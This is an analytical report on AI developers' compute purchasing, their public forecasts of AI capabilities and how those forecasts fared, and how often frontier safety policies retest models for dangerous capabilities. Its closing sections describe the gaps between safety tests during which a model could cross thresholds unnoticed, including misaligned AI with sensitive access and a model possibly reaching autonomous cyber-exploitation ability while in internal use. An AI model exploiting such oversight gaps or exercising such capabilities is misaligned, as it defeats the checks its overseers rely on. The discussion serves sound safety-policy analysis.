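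Anthropic therefore plans with scenarios instead of a single number. It picks several points in the cone, one to two years ahead, and works backwards from each to the compute it would have to buy now. In every scenario, it wants enough compute to keep its models at the frontier, serve its customers and supply its own staff. Rao said the company aims towards the top of the range. It also reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even if customers have to wait.

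### Hedging against a wrong forecast

Rao says the hardest case is when a company has bought compute for one point in the forecast cone and ends up at another. Anthropic's main protection is being able to move compute between uses. It runs training, internal work and customer requests on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and also AMD, according to Forlini. Software that took years to build assigns work to whichever chips suit it best. Anthropic also schedules training around customers' peak hours, according to a source quoted by Axios.

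Using several suppliers also protects Anthropic if one of them delivers late or raises its prices. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it, and the company warns in its share prospectus that they could put their own needs first. Anthropic has begun to lease data centres set up for its own use, which makes it less dependent on those three, but the five-year leases also make it harder to cut back.

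Contracts can add flexibility in several ways.

- **Staggered starts.** Rao describes Anthropic's contracts as a "layer cake" of compute that starts at different times. The company can adjust later orders as it learns more about demand.
- **Options.** At Lake Mariner, a data centre site meant for Anthropic, the first lease lasts ten years and comes with two five-year extension options. The tenant can keep the site if demand is strong without promising now to pay for twenty years.
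- **Short-term rental.** At the $1.25 billion a month that Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic's SpaceX contract would cost about $45 billion by May 2029. Thanks to the 90-day notice period, Anthropic is only ever bound to pay about $3.75 billion. SpaceX can also take the capacity back, perhaps just when Anthropic needs it most.
- **Resale.** A company with spare capacity can rent it out. SpaceX trains its own models on part of its hardware and rents out some of the rest. Dylan Patel thinks Meta can make the same choice.
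- **Customer commitments.** Anthropic offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Kahn puts the revenue it was still due under customer contracts at $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than one quarter's sales.

Developers pay more for flexibility. Dylan Patel estimates that SpaceX has charged $25 million to $40 million a year per megawatt for capacity that was ready to use, compared with $10 million to $15 million for capacity that customers order in advance. These hedges also work best when only one company has misjudged its demand. If demand for AI fell across the industry, every developer would have spare chips to rent out at the same time and would earn little from them.

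### Why Anthropic doesn't buy as much as its forecasts suggest

In a February 2026 interview, also covered by Fortune (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the company wasn't buying all the compute it could get. This seemed to contradict Amodei's forecast, which gave about even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. He means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any digital work. Such AI would be worth trillions of dollars a year.

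Amodei answered that forecasting capability is different from forecasting revenue. Customers need time to adopt even a very good product, and new drugs still have to be tested in trials and manufactured. Revenue in the trillions might come a year or two after the technology, or conceivably five, and developers would have to pay for data centres in the meantime.

Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year and stood at a yearly rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

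The $800 billion figure overstates the danger because it assumes that Anthropic would spend all its expected revenue on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei described a more realistic business that buys $100 billion of compute, uses half to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and uses the other half to train models. Leaving other costs aside, it makes a profit of $50 billion. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order about $667 billion of compute, and would still make a profit of about $133 billion if its revenue were only $800 billion.

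Amodei's other example, in which revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, is much stronger. Revenue would reach $250 billion, and the company would be more than $400 billion short in a single year. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised about $141 billion in total. The more realistic business breaks even if demand is a third below the forecast, but a company that plans for 15% monthly growth and gets 10% ends up two-thirds below its forecast after two years.

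Dwarkesh Patel objected that a developer whose AI amounted to a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could use the AI for its own research. Amodei replied that $1 trillion of compute a year would bring only "some gain" over $300 billion, since each extra dollar of research compute buys less than the one before. That was true of past research, but it is less certain once AI does the research. If a rival took the risk of buying more compute and its AI researchers used it well, Anthropic could lose its lead by being cautious.

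Events so far support Amodei. If revenue had grown tenfold a year from $10 billion, it would have reached a yearly rate of about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter of 2026, but the actual rate was about $67 billion. Anthropic had planned for less demand than it got, which led to outages, lost customers and expensive rented chips, but it survived and kept growing. Its purchase and lease obligations for the year after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, slightly more than the $67 billion rate. To afford them, it needs to keep growing, but at a rate far below tenfold a year.

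### Self-improvement in the investment case

Capability forecasts still influence how much developers and their backers spend. In programming, better models quickly led to more use, and Rao's team uses this as a guide to how demand may develop in other fields. A more ambitious forecast is that AI will improve itself, which would make compute valuable even before customers pay for it.

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said at a summit in Berkeley in August 2026 that recursive self-improvement is "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Sekhon acknowledged that AI revenue doesn't yet support the industry's capital spending and warned of an "air pocket", in which companies spend and the revenue never comes. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just spent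 $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was negative for the first time. Its cloud revenue had also grown 82%, so the spending wasn't all a bet on self-improvement.

Anthropic makes a similar bet. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

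Nobody can yet check the main assumption behind this investment case. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15% to 20%. METR's later estimates for Anthropic were much higher, but Google found no significant speed-up at its own lab. Even if self-improvement arrives, it may come after the bills are due, which is the problem Amodei described.

Developers may also have to choose how to split compute between customers and research. Dylan Patel expects them to give customers a shrinking share, because better models promise more profit later. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that if a company has 20 gigawatts and each can earn $100 billion a year, moving a tenth of them from customers to research means giving up $200 billion of revenue a year. A company with public shareholders may find that hard to defend.

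### Power, chips and money

Amodei argued that the industry is building roughly as much capacity as the capability forecasts imply, though no single company can safely do so. Dylan Patel is less optimistic about how long construction can keep up. The table compares their rough estimates of the capacity the industry will add worldwide each year.

| Year | Amodei | Dylan Patel |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts |
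| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | 50 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 100 gigawatts | 70 gigawatts |
| 2029 | 300 gigawatts | 90–100 gigawatts |

Amodei's and Patel's estimates for 2026 may differ partly because they count different things, but the growth rates matter more. Amodei extended a trend of construction tripling every year, while Patel started from what suppliers can make. Patel estimates that new chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation, so growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing power.

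Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the first limit on AI compute. It examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders would also be repaid last.

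The deal shows that lenders will finance a fast-growing developer if a stronger company shares the risk, but not whether they would do so in a slump. Broadcom and Google, which backs the rent on Anthropic's data centres, could then face claims on many such promises at once. Patel also thinks the wider supply chain is short of capital, and expects capital spending of about $2 trillion in 2027, when the leading developers will have revenue only in the hundreds of billions.

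Sites with electricity are harder to get than loans. Epoch AI notes that a site needs a large power connection, permits and equipment as well as land, which is why Anthropic's programme uses five sites from several developers at once. Patel has seen buyers resell gas turbines at a profit because a missing turbine can delay a whole data centre. State and local restrictions may slow construction further.

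Chips look like the tighter limit later in the decade. The most advanced ones are made with machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss to build them. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of these machines in 2030, but says that earlier in 2026 Zeiss didn't expect to need mirrors for that many. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that $6 billion of investment in chip factories adds enough production for another gigawatt every year, so suppliers have a strong incentive to expand. But each company waits for orders from its customers, so a surge in demand for AI takes years to reach Zeiss.

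Finished capacity, with chips installed and power connected, will probably be the scarcest resource for the next year or two. Developers are paying SpaceX two or three times the usual price, which they wouldn't do if money were the main constraint. They may soon have to pay such prices more widely. Dylan Patel calculates that for OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, they would have to take 70% to 80% of all new capacity that year, compared with about 30% in 2026. Outbidding everyone else for that share might cost $25 million to $50 million a megawatt, in which case a budget based on today's prices would buy half the planned compute or less.

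## What long-range forecasts have developers made, and how have they turned out?

A developer that orders compute for 2028 is relying on a forecast of what AI will be able to do that year. Some developers have publicly predicted when AI will have particular abilities, and a few of the predicted dates have now passed. Most of those forecasts either came true late or came true only under one interpretation of their wording.

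### How developers arrive at a date

Long-range forecasts usually start from a trend. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei recalled measuring how models improved when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000, and forecasting that the improvement would continue until training cost $10 billion. He extended the same trend and expected AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners within two to four years.

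Forecasting a date from the trend takes judgment, because no formula gives the loss at which a model would match the ability of a Nobel Prize winner. Amodei called the date a "hunch" in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Leaders also rely on evidence that outsiders can't see. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that "internal results" gave "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but the essay doesn't describe those results. Pachocki also calls large training runs experiments and writes that OpenAI is "sometimes surprised by their results". If a single run can surprise its developers, a forecast that spans several generations of models needs a wide margin of error.

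OpenAI prefers to name a milestone and a date. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would aim for an automated AI researcher and spell out what that means, instead of looking for a definition of AGI that pleases everyone, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

Neither company has published the reasoning that connects its data to its forecast dates. Anthropic has surveyed staff about whether a model could replace a junior researcher within three months, but in its statements about powerful AI it cites neither a staff survey nor an internal prediction market. In such a market, employees would bet on the outcome and the price would give a probability.

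### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the best-known forecast at the same Council on Foreign Relations event, on 10 March 2025. He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He gave no probability for either forecast.

The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025. Whether Amodei met it depends on whose code counts, and which code.

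- **All code, everywhere.** The forecast failed by a wide margin. Six months on, The Information asked Anthropic's own Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure was surely nowhere near 90%.
- **Code merged at Anthropic.** This came true about a year late. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at around 50% after seven months. Anthropic's later figures are over 80% for May 2026 and over 90% for September, or 14 and 18 months after the forecast.
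- **All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once.** Redwood Research thought this share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025, so the forecast was roughly right.

Redwood Research thinks the forecast naturally refers to merged code, and it expected Anthropic to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months. Even that sceptical estimate may have been slightly early.

Amodei has described the result more favourably. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked again, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Many news reports used only the first answer. In the February interview Amodei said it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's Labs group, has also presented the forecast as correct, according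 to ITPro.

Amodei fairly complains, though, that many critics misread the forecast. They took it to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers, but Amodei had said at the time that people would still specify what to build and make the design decisions. In February Amodei called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion".

The twelve-month part of Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. He said only that it "may" happen, so no result could contradict it. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, as of January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. Across Anthropic, people or untraced tools still accounted for up to a fifth of merged code in May.

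### Powerful AI by early 2027

Four days before that event, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House a formal submission on AI policy. The submission defines "powerful AI" as Amodei's "country of geniuses", which can also work on its own for hours, days or weeks and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

Anthropic and Amodei have forecast many times when this kind of AI will arrive. Lockwood quotes a forecast from January 2025 about AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Later forecasts appear in Anthropic's web post about the submission, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026).

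| Date and place | Wording | Stated probability | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Amodei | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | None | 2026 or 2027 |
| 6 March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None | Late 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025, web post | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | None ("we expect") | Around the start of 2027 |
| 10 March 2025, Amodei | "another two years, three years, maybe four years" | 70% or 80% | March 2027 to March 2029 |
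| January 2026, essay | "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | None | 2027 or later |
| February 2026, Amodei | "more like one to two, maybe more like one to three" | About 50%, and 90% within ten years | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| June 2026, essay | if scaling laws continue "only a year or two longer" | None ("likely") | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Whether the forecast has slipped depends on which earlier forecast it is compared with. The web post implied a wait of about 22 months. Fifteen months later, the June essay implied a wait of about 18 more, so the expected date had become almost a year later. But the middle of the range Amodei gave on 10 March was three years, which makes the June date slightly early. The submission also gives a third deadline, stating at the start that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

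The earliest of these forecast periods has begun, but it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August. That share is far from all of it but has grown fast.

The submission also forecast that by 2027, training one leading model would need computing clusters that draw about five gigawatts. The analyst Dylan Patel estimated that pretraining Mythos took under 200 megawatts, less than 4% of that. Reinforcement learning adds to the total and 2027 hasn't begun, but a single run would have to draw far more power within a year for the forecast to come true.

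Google DeepMind has been more tentative. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, its researchers said powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, but they stressed their uncertainty and gave no probability.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced two targets in a livestream in October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman as saying "We think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman wrote in a recap that the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of chips and that "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

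The word "intern" is vague, and OpenAI made it more specific over time. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that would handle tasks that take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI declared that it had met the target. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

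The task length was public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent it after seeing its results. But other parts of the description changed. "Autonomous" became "under human direction", and the September announcement omits the number of chips the intern runs on.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The article accepts that the measurements are probably accurate, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

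OpenAI deserves some credit for naming a date eleven months ahead and warning that it might miss it. When it declared success, it also described its methods and published evidence that weakened its claim, including how often people had to step in. Fortune called the result an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading developer. The comparison with an intern also has some basis, since human interns need direction too. Before the deadline, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be a better choice than a human research intern for most tasks.

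OpenAI probably did meet its definition, but the definition was easy to meet because it refers to a system that "can" do tasks lasting a few days without setting a minimum success rate. Such a system might succeed at nine in ten of these tasks or one in fifty. The longest tasks for which the announcement's text gives a figure take four to eight hours, well short of a few days, and most of the successes on those tasks needed human help.

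Altman soon dropped the qualifications. At the company's developer conference on 29 September, he said "We now have an AI research intern", which Constantin (2026) used as a headline.

The 2028 target could turn out the same way. Altman first described a "true automated AI researcher". In September OpenAI described one that works under human supervision. A plan OpenAI published in June was looser still. Under that plan, AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research together with OpenAI's staff by March 2028, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). A developer might already be close to that, depending on what counts as considerable. OpenAI could make the 2028 announcement more believable by publishing a set of tasks now, with a required success rate and an outside judge.

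### A model that arrived late

Forecasts of product releases are easier to check. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro, then due to be the company's flagship model, would arrive in June 2026. It was still in testing in July, and on 3 September Google's website listed it as "coming soon", as Shao (2026) reports in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. By October Google was publishing safety results for a newer generation, Gemini 4 Argon.

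Google discarded several candidates for the delayed flagship because they didn't improve enough on Flash, its smaller and cheaper line, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Shao. Flash models take less compute to modify, so several teams can try different approaches at once, and Google had released four of them since May. The delay therefore doesn't mean that Google's scaling laws failed, since a flagship can perform exactly as its developer predicted and still not be worth releasing if a cheaper model has nearly caught up. To forecast a release date, a company also has to predict how well its other models will perform.

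### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it comes with resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what must happen, by when, and who decides whether it did. Amodei's code forecast had a deadline but didn't specify whose code. Anyone could have scored it if he had said, "By 10 September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic, with a probability of 65%."

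The 65% is Redwood Research's reading. If "three to six months" meant that Amodei's middle guess was four and a half months, then the chance of success within six months was perhaps 65%. The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the merged-code reading, the event hadn't happened by the deadline, so Amodei's score is 0.65² ≈ 0.42. A forecast of 25% would have scored 0.06.

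A score on one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. A fairer test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Measuring this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts at 70% could easily see anywhere from 10 to 18 come true. Amodei has given only a few probabilities in public, and most concern the same event, so it will be years before anyone can calculate a useful score.

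Most of the other statements can't be scored, because "may", "could" and "plausible" fit any outcome. Redwood Research also had to guess whether Anthropic's "we expect" meant a 50% probability or something else.

### How outside forecasters compare

In autumn 2025 Redwood Research gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, and assumed that Anthropic meant around 50%. It also proposed a test. The forecast is clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the following:

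- fully or almost fully automate AI research and development
- do the same for the remote part of scientific research at most companies
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood Research put the chance that powerful AI won't arrive in time at 94%, and Anthropic put it at 50%. If it doesn't arrive in time, their Brier scores will be 0.004 and 0.25 respectively. If it does, they will be 0.88 and 0.25. Arrival would be the stronger evidence about who forecast better, because it would favour Anthropic by about eight to one, while non-arrival would favour Redwood Research by less than two to one. Dismissing Anthropic's forecasting in July 2027 because of this one miss would therefore be an overreaction.

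Redwood Research and Amodei disagree much less about the longer term. Redwood Research thinks transformative AI is more likely than not within ten years, and Amodei puts the chance at 90%. They disagree about how soon AI's help with research will greatly speed up progress. Redwood Research argued that existing trends were too slow for 2027, that AI can speed up engineering a lot before overall progress changes much, and that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen about once a decade. The counterargument it found most persuasive was that AI had gone from being almost unable to write software as an agent to being decent at it in 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering.

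Because Anthropic had published no intermediate forecasts, Redwood Research worked out what should happen first if powerful AI arrived in March 2027. By September 2026, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months, and research engineers would be about five times as fast. By December, AI would do virtually all research engineering.

Progress on real work has so far been slower than Anthropic's dates require. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of day-long tasks without help, which is far short of what Anthropic forecast. But progress on benchmarks has been faster than the trend that the sceptics at Redwood Research relied on, which implied a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, on a revised set of tasks.

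The Redwood Research author also gave a personal median forecast of about the start of 2032 for full automation of research engineering at the leading company, but thought it could plausibly happen before 2029. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is almost four years earlier than that median. The gap may be smaller if OpenAI again chooses a modest definition of its target.

### Reasons to predict early or late

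Forecasting an early date helps a developer raise money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Amodei was warning about the speed of AI, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. OpenAI published its June plan on the day it confidentially filed for its own share sale, and 新智元 doubts that this was a coincidence.

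Forecasting early dates also helps with lobbying. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the government for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and for tighter controls on chip exports. Both requests are more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away, but a company that sincerely expected powerful AI soon would make the same requests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to slow down, which is hard to explain if the only aim were to sell more AI. Karpf replies that Anthropic was already winning the race, so it shouldn't set the pace.

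Developers also have reasons to predict late dates. A forecaster who names an early date risks ridicule, and Amodei joked in 2025 that people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". Developers that forecast a dangerous ability have to explain why their safeguards aren't ready. And a company that buys compute for an early date can go bankrupt if the date slips by a year, which is why Anthropic ordered less than Amodei's hunch would justify. Its orders are probably a better guide to how wide a range of dates it takes seriously than the single year its chief executive favours.

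Making no specific forecast is safer for a developer than making one, and Redwood Research worried that its own criticism would discourage companies from forecasting. It promised to praise chief executives who make clear forecasts about the next 3 to 12 months. It was more concerned that Amodei hadn't plainly admitted that a forecast about code was wrong than that the forecast had been too optimistic. Anthropic's plans for limiting catastrophic risk depend partly on people believing its warnings, and people have less reason to believe them if the company won't acknowledge when a forecast was wrong.

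## How often are forecasts and capability tests redone?

Forecasts and capability tests go out of date as models improve, so developers need a rule for when to redo them. The rule usually appears in a frontier safety policy, where a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A developer can schedule new tests by date, by growth in compute, or in response to events, and Anthropic has tried all three.

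### Dates, compute and events

A calendar schedule is the easiest to check. But models may improve slightly or a great deal in six months, and deadlines can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of the policy that one round in 2024 finished three days late because staff were still refining their elicitation (the methods they use to bring out a model's best performance). The delay was probably the right choice, because a rushed test can make a model look safer than it is.

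A developer can instead retest whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the arithmetic doubles it. Under this rule, tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A developer that retests after every fourfold increase would then test about every 7.6 months. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the developer would test every 3.8 months.

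Nobody can measure effective compute precisely. The fourfold rule could require a test every three months or every eleven, depending on where the rate of algorithmic progress falls within the range Ho and colleagues estimated. The rule also misses improvements that add little training compute, such as better tools or prompts.

The most natural trigger for a new round of forecasts and tests is an event, most commonly a model release. But testing at release is too late for a model that staff already use inside the company, and it never happens if the company stops releasing models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. During such a pause, a company that reported only at release could continue training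 and report nothing. Incidents and surprising results can also trigger a test, but someone has to notice them, and by then the model already exists.

### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July, as current on 2 December. It covers four dangers:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
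- AI that replaces the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones
- misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems
- AI that automates research, for which Anthropic currently tests only AI research.

Anthropic's policy sets dates for reports rather than for tests. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision.

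Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests models during development and before deployment for capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It relies on tests it can repeat quickly and occasionally runs deeper studies to check that those tests still work. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI publishes the test results in a system card with each major release instead of in a periodic risk report.

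OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says this document shows how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

In its original Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In February 2025, it dropped both numbers and said instead that it intended to test its strongest models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. Its early-warning tests are meant to alert staff before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google publishes findings on individual models, as it did for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

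Anthropic's commitment is the easiest of these for outsiders to check. If seven months pass without a risk report, Anthropic has broken its policy, whereas it's hard to tell when a company has stopped testing "regularly".

### Why Anthropic gave up its compute trigger

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included a safety margin intended to keep a model from crossing a dangerous threshold between tests. Anthropic planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements to a model's later training and tools. It wanted its tests to trigger a warning once a model had a sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the threshold. If a model narrowly passed, its effective compute could then grow at most fourfold before the next test, to two-thirds of the amount needed.

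In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. In one area, staff hadn't designed their tests to establish the margin. Anthropic would instead informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect its models' abilities.

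Anthropic judged that this change posed minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026 it was less confident that improvement would be smooth. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

Anthropic dropped the compute trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and introduced periodic risk reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it makes an argument about the overall risk, using tests as part of the evidence. The risk reports come less often than system cards because Anthropic wants them to be more thorough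 and to stay applicable for several months.

Anthropic's tests were also becoming less conclusive. Two weeks before the rewrite, it wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. A compute trigger determines when a company runs a test, which helps little once the test can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The change still had a drawback, because a fixed range of three to six months doesn't shrink when progress speeds up.

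### How large a margin six months requires

METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If two reports were six months apart, the horizon would grow by a factor of roughly 3.2 between them (2^(6/3.6)). The table compares this estimate with METR's March 2025 estimate of seven months.

| Gap | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
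|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 2.0 times |

A three-month gap now allows about as much growth as a six-month gap did on the older trend. A developer would have to test about twice as often to keep the same margin. Anthropic has instead lengthened its testing interval, from three months in 2023 to as many as six.

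Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place before any of its models reaches a horizon of 100 hours. If it tests every three months, it has to act once a model reaches 56 hours. If it tests every six months, it has to act at 31 hours. If it tests every six months and the safeguards take two months to build, it has to act at 21 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

The seven-month row applies to readers of Anthropic's risk reports. A report's description of the company's models can already be 30 days old at publication, and the next report may not appear for six months, so readers may be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic also tests new models when it releases them, so its own staff rarely go that long without new results. The 30-day rule for internal models can also shorten this gap, but the 30 days start only once Anthropic has decided that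 a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for deciding.

These margins are probably too small, because they assume that the test result is exact and that progress follows the trend. The top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than five times METR's central estimate, and an error that large would use up the whole margin for a six-month gap. The time horizon is also only a stand-in, because a model's ability to help make a weapon could grow faster or slower than its ability to write software.

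### Thresholds that depend on a forecast

A developer can also gain time by acting on a forecast instead of waiting for a test result. Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows this, since one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and continued progress must seem likely to accelerate improvement further.

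In the first amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in the second amendment, on 10 November 2026, that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on the abilities of its existing ones. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

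Acting on a forecast gives Anthropic more time to prepare, but outsiders can't check the decision against a test score. The decision may not have been early, since METR thinks Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the threshold.

The threshold has also changed. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anyone who predicted in February when Anthropic would meet its threshold was therefore predicting a slightly different event from the one it announced in November.

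Either of two signs can show that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The late sign is a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace lasting for several months. OpenAI would develop about three new generations of models in three months at that pace, so waiting for the late sign would leave it very little time to prepare.

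### How Astra overtook the schedule

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed its first model with High cybersecurity capability. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached the night before.

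OpenAI went from the first threshold to a possible breach of the next in about six months. A company that tested only every six months might have had no warning in between, and Astra was already running inside OpenAI.

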